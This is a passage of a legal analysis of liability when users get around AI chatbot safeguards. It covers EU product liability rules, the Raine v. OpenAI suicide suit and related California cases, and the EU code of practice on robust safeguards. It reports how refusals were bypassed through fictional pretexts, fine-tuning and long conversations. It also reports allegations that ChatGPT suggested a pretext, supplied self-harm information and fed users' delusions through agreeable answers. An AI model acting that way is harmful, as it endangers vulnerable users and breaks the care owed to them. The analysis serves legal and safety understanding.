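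*Liriano* leaves room for a failure-to-warn claim, which would be most useful to businesses that unintentionally make a model dangerous by altering it. A developer that knows retraining can weaken refusals, even when the new data is harmless, may have to tell the businesses that download the model. It could also tell them about a separate filter they can run alongside the model. The hospital would find such a claim harder to make because the attacker removed the refusals on purpose.

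A developer that gives its model away may still face product liability, because the Restatement's general rule, quoted in *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014), applies to those in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" products. However, a court could doubt that a free research release counts as commercial distribution.

If another company builds the altered model into an app, a victim may try to sue the original developer as the maker of a component. Conway allowed such a claim against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI. According to Rinkerman, a component maker can be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only posts its model online takes no part in the integration, so the victim would have to show that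 the model was defective when the developer released it.

Someone who retrains a model and publishes the result has a weaker defense than the original developer. They cannot blame a later alteration for the missing refusals, because the model already lacked them when it was published. But a hobbyist who posts one altered model may not be in the business of distributing products. The victim would then have to prove negligence, and might recover little even after winning.

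## The European Union's new product liability rules for software

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but European legislators have settled the question. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, including software, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, so products released that day would have fallen under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the error in May.

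Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, victims may temporarily have to rely on the old national rules, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it has been put into national law. The national laws should eventually be similar, because states may adopt stricter or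 looser rules only where the directive allows it.

### Which products and injuries count

The European Union's adopted text, *Liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. Under recital 13, software is a product even if customers use it only over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Under the same recital, information such as e-books and media files is not a product, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. A European claimant would do better to blame the software that produced the answer, as Megan Garcia did in her Florida suit, than the answer itself.

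Models already on the market, such as Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, remain under the 1985 directive. Januschewsky notes that lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software. A later update could bring such a model under the new rules, because recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly released at the time of the modification. Retraining that gave the model new hacking abilities might count as a substantial modification, but a small adjustment to a filter probably would not.

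Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital has no claim under the directive, but a patient injured as a result may have one. If the criminal instead empties someone's bank account, that person's claim would probably fail, because recital 24 excludes purely financial losses. Much of the damage from cybercrime therefore falls outside these rules.

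### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but because the standard is what people are "entitled to" expect, a court decides what safety the public at large may demand, whatever customers actually believe. A reputation for weak filters therefore does little to protect a developer from liability. The developer also cannot rely on a published warning that jailbreaks probably exist, because under recital 31 a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

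The court must consider all the circumstances. Article 7 lists some of them, including the product's design, how the manufacturer presents it, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The list does not include the cost of a better design, and the claimant does not have to propose one.

In the hypothetical example in the negligence discussion, a developer with two filters could decline to add another layer that cost more than it saved, and anyone injured as a result had no negligence claim. Under the directive, that person could still win by showing that the two filters together gave less protection than the public was entitled to expect. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the extra layer cost more than it saved, and it would bear some of the risk that negligence law leaves with victims.

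Cost may still affect the result indirectly. The public is hardly entitled to expect an unbreakable safeguard if nobody can build one, and a court might say the same of a safeguard that would make the model useless. A developer can argue that its product was not defective if an expert spent weeks inventing a new attack, but that argument is much weaker if a teenager got past the safeguard by saying that a question was for a story.

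Under Article 7, a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists, so a rival's stronger safeguard is useful evidence of a defect but not proof. FAR.AI's comparison of models would help a claimant more by showing how little effort a known attack needed to break the defendant's model than by showing that a rival's model was harder to break.

Failure to meet a safety-relevant cybersecurity requirement is another factor that can make a product defective. In a jailbreak, however, the user attacks the safeguard, whereas an ordinary security flaw lets an outsider attack the product's owner. A claimant would need a requirement that covers users' attacks on safeguards, and the EU's AI Act is the most likely place to find one.

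Article 7 also includes a factor for products whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms. This factor could apply to a separate filter sold for other firms' chatbots whenever the filter misses a dangerous request. It fits a general chatbot less well, because people don't use a chatbot to prevent damage.

### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot use this defense for defects in software, or for a lack of updates needed to keep a product safe, while the product remains within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers plainly has control of it.

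Suppose a filter is adequate in January, but by June attackers have found a simple way around it. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that the filter worked at launch. Under Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a company that does not fix the weakness may have to pay for the injuries that follow. New York's *Robinson* rule, by contrast, concerns what happens to a machine after it leaves the manufacturer.

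It is less clear whether the directive covers open-weight models. It exempts free and open-source software only if the software is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services may be liable. If another business builds the model into an app, a victim can sue the app's maker, and can usually also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the app defective.

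Under Article 4, a modification counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. A developer whose license lets anyone alter the model for any purpose could therefore lose the defense that someone else removed the refusals later. Forbidding their removal would help preserve that defense. But recital 14 describes open-source software as software that users may freely modify, so a developer that forbids some modifications may lose the open-source exemption if it would otherwise have qualified.

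A business that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then offers it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. This rule does not cover a criminal who trains away the model's refusals for private use. The victim then has a claim against the original developer only if the model was defective when it was released.

### The defense for undiscoverable risks

Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk defense. Under Recital 52, that state means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot use the defense just by showing that its own engineers were unaware of the defect.

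A developer would struggle to use this defense for a known class of jailbreak, even if it had never seen the exact prompt. If testers have long known that a model answers dangerous questions when a user presents them as fiction, the discoverable defect is the model's weakness to that whole class of prompts. All the weaknesses in FAR.AI's comparison belonged to known classes. The defense would be difficult even if no fix were known, because Article 11 concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, not whether anyone could repair it.

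The defense is more plausible for a new kind of attack that only the attacker knew about. The attack shows that someone could find the weakness, but secret knowledge is arguably not accessible to the developer. The developer would still have to act once the method became public. Article 11 mentions both the time of release and the period of control, while recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports judging a hosted model by what people knew up to the injury. Where the defense looks strongest, the developer may not need it, because a safeguard that fails only against an unprecedented attack is probably not defective.

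Member states may also exclude this defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A state could remove the defense specifically for AI models if it showed that the change was proportionate and served the public interest.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Few outsiders could do this for a failed filter without the developer's records. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Under recital 42, this evidence can include documents the developer must compile for the case, such as a table of every jailbreak its testers reported before launch. The court can keep trade secrets confidential,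 and it should be willing to do the same for working jailbreaks.

Courts presume that a product was defective if its developer fails to disclose relevant evidence. They also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If a chatbot gave a dangerous recipe in response to a plain request, that might count as an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle in recital 46. A jailbreak usually would not, because the user has to work to get the answer.

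A further presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case, particularly because of technical complexity. They need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. Under Recital 48, a person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works to qualify.

This could decide a case about an attacker who had other options. In one version of the earlier example, a filter had a 60% chance of preventing the crime, after allowing for the chance that the attacker would find a substitute. Recital 48 notes that national courts often require a high degree of probability. A 60% chance may fall short of that, but it should be enough to show a likely cause. The developer could answer that the difficulty lies in guessing what a criminal would have done, not in technical complexity. The developer could also rebut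 any of these presumptions, for instance with log evidence that the attacker was already using a rival's model.

Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted looser wording for "excessive difficulties", but doubts that the directive permits it. The firm also warns that many member states do not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers from disclosure. In those states, a developer may have to hand over emails in which its in-house lawyers discuss a known jailbreak.

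### The user and the stranger

Suppose the 14-year-old who got past the filters with a story is injured by following the chatbot's instructions. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behavior of children. The child has a good argument that the product was defective, especially if the developer advertised it for teenagers. Article 15 prevents the developer from relying on terms of service that exclude liability.

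The developer's best remaining argument is that the child was at fault. Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim's fault contributed to the damage. A judge would probably treat a 14-year-old leniently, but an adult who spent a weekend getting past several filters to obtain instructions for a homemade explosive, and was then injured by the explosive, could well recover nothing.

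A stranger injured by such a user has not contributed to the injury, and Article 13 also removes much of the superseding-cause defense. The developer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, as when a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability (Recital 55). The developer can try to recover money from the third party afterwards, but it bears the loss if the third party cannot pay.

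The stranger will find it harder to prove the defect. Recital 46 limits foreseeable use to what a product is intended or designed for and to uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer can argue that a terrorist's use of its chatbot fits neither category, and that a kitchen knife does not become defective when a murderer uses it. The stranger can reply that foreseeable use is only one of many relevant circumstances, and that the example in recital 55, the exploitation of a vulnerability, also usually involves a crime.

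That reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The recital most naturally describes a criminal who attacks somebody else's product, for example by hacking a smart lock to enter a house, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot uses their own tool to harm someone else. The stranger has a better case when the developer has promoted its safeguards against this kind of misuse, because the public may then be entitled to rely on them. This also distinguishes the chatbot from a knife, which has no comparable safeguard to fail. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final word on how to read the directive.

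### Claims that remain under national law

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, a law for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

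Members of the European Parliament argued over the decision again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

The withdrawal matters most to victims the product liability directive does not cover. The hospital with the disabled computers and the person with the empty bank account can still sue under national law, but in an ordinary fault-based claim they must show that the developer was careless. They also cannot use the directive's presumptions, so their chances may depend on which country's law applies and how readily its courts order a company to hand over its test results.

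## Lawsuits over chatbot users who got around safeguards

When a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards and is harmed, the developer can blame the user. OpenAI does so in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the California suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents respond that he hardly had to get past any safeguards.

### The Raines' complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. According to Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By January 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him, and he died on April 11. The parents claim, under both strict product liability and negligence, that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They also sue for wrongful death and unfair business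 practices.

Besides damages, the Raines want a court order. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* lists its main terms: age checks for all users, parental controls, a feature that ends conversations about suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Such an order would require specific safeguards instead of leaving OpenAI to decide what to change, as damages alone would.

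The family later amended the complaint to add a history of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that from July 2022 OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to give distressed users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

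The lawyers probably overstate this change. The 2022 guidelines, as they quote them, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all discussion of it. The 2025 version still said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. The family's claim doesn't depend on the lawyers' stronger reading. If ChatGPT gave a suicidal teenager information usable for self-harm, it broke the rule against enabling self-harm, which OpenAI had kept.

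The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger. Its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. Yet no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The law firm Tyson & Mendes considers this perhaps the most startling allegation in the case. The monitoring also had gaps, and gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%.

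### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, and denied the claims. Its defenses included lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*.

OpenAI argued that the full chats show ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people. Adam had also told ChatGPT that people close to him ignored his cries for help, according to the filing quoted by Carrier Management (2025).

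OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also argued that Adam broke the terms by getting around its guardrails, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

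OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". PC Gamer quotes him as saying that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam for violating its terms. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that he also accused OpenAI of ignoring the most damaging facts.

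The 100 referrals are good evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it often worked as intended, but weaker evidence that it was adequate. If each referral was a response to a different flagged message, just over a quarter of the 377 flagged messages led to one, though the two counts may not cover the same messages. A referral does little good if the model then provides the dangerous information. Each referral also supports the family's argument that the system had detected that a user was in danger.

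### Whether he defeated the safeguard

OpenAI says that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The Raines describe one such exchange in their amended complaint. ChatGPT had told their son that it could help if he was asking about suicide for a piece of writing, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he then asked for specifics, it first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but it answered after he said he was building a character.

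OpenAI can accurately say that the user gave a false reason to get an answer the model had withheld, but the family can also accurately say that ChatGPT suggested that reason and accepted it after one sentence. Edelson PC argues that the chatbot taught the user how to get around its protections.

The family's account makes the safeguard look very weak. Presenting a dangerous question as fiction is a well-known trick that required no technical skill from Adam. The system also had months of evidence about him. A new user who asks the same question for a novel may well be writing one, but that explanation is much harder to believe from a teenager who has repeatedly talked about ending his life, and a careful developer might not accept it.

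The lawyers allege that OpenAI's rules prevented the model from making this distinction by instructing it to assume the best intentions and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. OpenAI had reasons to give users the benefit of the doubt, since novelists, nurses and worried friends all ask about suicide, and a model that treats them with suspicion is less useful to them. That loss is part of the burden of a stricter safeguard. But it is a weak reason to forgo the safeguard once the model has strong evidence that a particular user is in danger.

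The sealed transcripts could change this assessment if they show more determined efforts to deceive the model. They could also help the family, whose lawyers say that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even at the start of an exchange, which would mean that Adam had no safeguard to get around in those cases. A jury may therefore have to decide, for each important answer, whether Adam used a pretext to get it.

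### Long conversations and copyright refusals

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement about how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. The company acknowledged that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

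This admission makes the misuse defense harder to sustain. A person who keeps talking to a chatbot is using it normally, and OpenAI had designed the product for long conversations. If the length of a conversation alone weakened the safeguard, the user did nothing to get around it. The Raines argue similarly, under the consumer expectations test, that a reasonable consumer would not expect safety features to degrade in normal use.

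The negligence claim depends partly on when OpenAI learned of the weakness. More than four months after Adam's death, the company said only that it had learned of it "over time". The family's lawyers rely partly on test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in tests that appear to have used single prompts, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions before releasing it.

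The gap between the scores is suggestive, but the longer tests may also have used harder questions. The tests also do not establish what OpenAI knew in April 2025. The family can still argue that a careful developer would have tested long conversations before releasing a product built for them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but the family would have to show that such tests were already practical in 2024.

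The Raines' lawyers cite the admission to prove that OpenAI knew its product was unsafe, but elsewhere they call the problem of long conversations a distraction from the company's decision to drop its refusal rule. The two theories would call for different remedies. If the safeguard wore down over time, OpenAI needed better training or a separate filter that does not weaken as a conversation grows, whereas it needed a different rule if it had told the model to keep talking.

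The lawyers compare self-harm with copyright to show that a stricter rule was feasible. ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of a copyrighted book, and the lawyers say that OpenAI also has technology to stop such conversations but chose not to use it for suicide. This evidence resembles the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, except that OpenAI already had the technology and used it against a less serious danger.

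The comparison is less useful for deciding what ChatGPT should have done next. Refusing to reproduce a book does the user little harm, while ending a conversation with a suicidal person might leave them more isolated. The model could instead refuse to discuss suicide methods and keep encouraging the person to contact someone who can help. A court could find this a reasonable alternative design without accepting the family's demand that ChatGPT end every such conversation. The copyright refusals are useful evidence for that finding because they show that the model could consistently decline one kind of request.

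### Terms of use, age and shared fault

Breaking a company's terms of use does not by itself defeat a negligence or product claim. The terms are a contract, which a minor in California can generally cancel. They may still be evidence that OpenAI warned users not to seek advice on self-harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also cited a term against relying on ChatGPT as the only source of factual information. That term is relevant to complaints about false answers, but the Raines complain about answers that were dangerous because their son could use them.

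Misuse safeguards would have almost no legal weight if a user's breach of the terms were a complete defense. These safeguards exist to handle requests that the terms forbid, so the developer could escape liability in nearly every case in which one failed.

California's product misuse defense is also narrower than OpenAI's list of improper uses suggests. The state's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should be considered the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI would struggle to argue that conversations with suicidal users were unforeseeable, because it trained ChatGPT to respond to those users and wrote rules for doing so. It has a better chance with a comparative fault defense.

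Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and reduces the damages by the claimant's share. California has used a pure form of the rule since *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), so claimants can recover something even if they were mostly at fault. The California Supreme Court extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to the user, the developer would pay at most $8 million.

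Adam's age should reduce any share of fault assigned to him, because the law compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience. OpenAI can respond that he was too young to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. But the complaint alleges that nobody enforced the age limit and that a memory feature had stored his age. If this is true, the company had information that he was a minor and kept serving him.

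Some courts go further and refuse to reduce damages when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court did not let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for the act its staff should have guarded against. The hospital had the patient in its care, whereas OpenAI had no comparable control over Adam. The reasoning is still relevant to a safeguard meant for suicidal users, because the safeguard was supposed to address the conduct that OpenAI calls misuse.

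### Suicide as a cause of death

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a careless defendant is not liable for the suicide of someone who could still control the impulse, but may be liable if its conduct left the person unable to resist. The court applied a broader rule to defendants who intentionally caused serious mental distress.

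OpenAI can use *Tate* to argue that Adam made his own decision and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT. The Raines can answer that ChatGPT deepened his despair and separated him from people who might have helped. They can also argue that suicide is exactly the risk a self-harm safeguard is meant to reduce. A hacker's victim could make the same kind of argument about a missing filter.

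An earlier illness does not by itself rule out causation, because under California law the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one. But the family would lose if Adam would have died in the same way and at the same time without ChatGPT's help, so his history matters most if OpenAI can use it as evidence that he would have. Evidence that he repeatedly turned to the chatbot for information and reassurance would support the family.

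OpenAI may also dispute that it owed a duty to prevent suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. That decision helps OpenAI against a claim that it should have called someone. It helps less against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him dangerous information, because nobody accused the pastors of supplying the means.

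### Section 230 and free speech

The strength of OpenAI's safeguards might not matter if either of its two other legal defenses succeeded. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social network over what a user posts. A company loses this protection for material it helped to create or develop.

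Section 230 fits ChatGPT's answers poorly because ChatGPT generates them itself. OpenAI can argue that the answers derive from other people's text or that the user's prompts shaped them. Neither argument is strong, because the model did not simply pass on someone else's message. Although Adam wrote the pretext, his parents are suing over ChatGPT's response to it.

If a court disagrees, the family has a second argument. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case brought after three young men died in a fast-moving car, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed. The court reasoned that the claim concerned the company's own design, not another person's post. A California state court does not have to follow that decision but could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's missing safeguards or its memory feature.

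The First Amendment may give OpenAI a better defense. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the death was not foreseeable. If ChatGPT's answers are speech, OpenAI can argue that a jury should not hold it liable for their content.

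The comparison with a song is imperfect because Osbourne addressed the public and knew nothing about the listener, whereas ChatGPT responded to one person who had described his plans. Courts have also distinguished between discussing suicide and helping with it. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, including through words. A court that followed this approach might protect ChatGPT's philosophical remarks about death but still allow a claim over practical help.

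Judge Conway refused at an early stage of *Garcia* to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The California judge may consider that reasoning but is not bound by it. Claims about age checks or a failure to act on flagged messages raise fewer free-speech problems, because the jury would not have to find fault with anything ChatGPT wrote.

### The coordinated California cases

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared questions and the exchange of evidence, but it does not merge the claims or require a single trial. Murphy paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over.

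OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. Coordination can spare the parties from questioning the same witnesses repeatedly, but it makes it harder for a family with an early or unusual case to proceed at its own speed.

Seven of the other claimants had asked for the order. Their petition describes four deaths and three people who say ChatGPT gave them delusions. All seven suits, like *Raine*, concern GPT-4o and claim defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. In the four suits over deaths, the families also claim negligence per se, based on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. They may struggle to prove that the company acted deliberately, since its software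 produced the words.

More suits followed, including one that Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports was filed by a Canadian mother over her daughter's suicide. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that four people or families filed new suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026. One is James Gates's suit over his wife's alleged attempt to kill him, which other reports date to November. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring the others, expected them to join the coordinated proceeding.

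By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In that court, as in Florida, OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning that day whether the law could hold the company responsible.

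### Suits in which nobody defeated a safeguard

Many of these claimants do not say that anyone tricked ChatGPT. In the petition, the lawyers blame features such as its memory, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users. Individual complaints may also describe pretexts, but a chatbot can reinforce a person's delusions without that person breaking any rule or disguising any request.

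Charbel Habib sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after the boy mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. According to The San Francisco Focal, Mathias later told the chatbot he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and it helped him.

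On those facts, Mathias concealed nothing, so OpenAI could not blame the failure on a jailbreak. The case concerns whether ChatGPT should have recognized a plain statement of intent. Testing a safeguard against skilled attackers would reveal little about that, because a model could resist every known jailbreak and still respond badly to a child who openly states their intent.

In two other suits from October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, both adults, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Tech Justice Law says that Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, while Works wanted a reliable source of information. Neither purpose is misuse in the ordinary sense. A refusal filter might not have helped them, because the danger they describe built up gradually through agreeable answers rather than through one forbidden request.

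A further claim, negligent undertaking, may suit cases in which a safeguard never engaged. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim. Under the doctrine, someone who undertakes to protect others must do so with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to protect them in the first place. The claimant usually has to show that the careless effort increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of its advertised protections would have a good argument for reliance.

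State governments are suing over those advertisements directly. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits on the same day as Habib, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent. California's attorney general filed a similar suit in November, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In a deception case, an easily defeated safeguard matters because customers may have believed it was stronger. The standard depends on what the company promised, so a developer that clearly disclosed the weakness would have a better defense.

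### What a ruling on circumvention would have to decide

A court would first have to define circumvention. It could define it by the user's purpose, so that anyone who knowingly gives a false reason has circumvented the safeguard, however easy that was. Or it could define it by the effort required, so that a pretext a careful developer would have expected does not count. Adam's remark about building a character could be circumvention under the first definition but not the second.

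Courts can use both definitions, the first to assess the user's fault and the second to assess the developer's. A jury could find that a user lied to the model and also that OpenAI was careless to believe the lie. It would then divide responsibility between them.

The court would also have to decide what the developer should have taken into account. The model's answer may look reasonable if the court considers only the message in which the user gave the pretext, but reckless if it includes the earlier conversations, the flagged messages and the user's age. The broader view is fair in *Raine* because OpenAI already had that information through its memory feature and monitoring. A developer that stores less about its users would have less to consider, although a jury might then ask whether it should have checked.

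These questions will be hard to resolve on an early motion, because a California judge must then accept the facts alleged in the complaint, including the allegation that ChatGPT suggested the pretext. OpenAI would later have to prove misuse and comparative fault with evidence from the full transcripts, and the family would have to prove that a better safeguard would have made a difference.

A ruling on Adam's conduct would also resolve little in the case brought by Suzanne Adams's estate, part of the same proceeding, because nobody has suggested that she tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

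## What the EU code of practice requires of safeguards

In the California cases, a jury may have to decide how hard ChatGPT's safeguards should have been to get around. In Europe, OpenAI has already committed to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out this commitment in its safety and security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which published it on 10 July 2025. The chapter applies only to the most capable models. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

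The chapter also covers only systemic risks, which are dangers arising from these models' advanced abilities that could spread widely enough to affect, for example, public health or security. Every signatory must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. One user's plan to poison a spouse is probably too small to count. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, so if many chatbot users developed delusions, that might qualify.

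### The wording of Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 of the code consists of one sentence and a list of examples. Signatories must adopt safety mitigations (the code's term for misuse safeguards and similar precautions) that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which an attacker can do to remove its refusals.

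The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. A filter that is too easy to circumvent is therefore not appropriate, even if it is cheap and never inconveniences innocent users.

Under the commitment this measure belongs to, safeguards must be robust enough to keep the model's systemic risks acceptable, though the measure itself does not specify this. The strength they need therefore depends on what an attacker gains by breaking them. A model that helps a hacker little more than a search engine does may need hardly any filter against hacking, while one that can find unknown flaws in hospital software needs strong protection. The filter does not have to provide all of that protection. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering, refusal training, monitoring, and limiting access to vetted users, and none is compulsory.

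Signatories must also take the model's "release and distribution strategy" into account, which matters most for open-weight models. It is hard to argue that this relaxes the requirements for those models on the ground that nobody can stop people from retraining a model they have downloaded. Measure 5.1 names fine-tuning attacks, and signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

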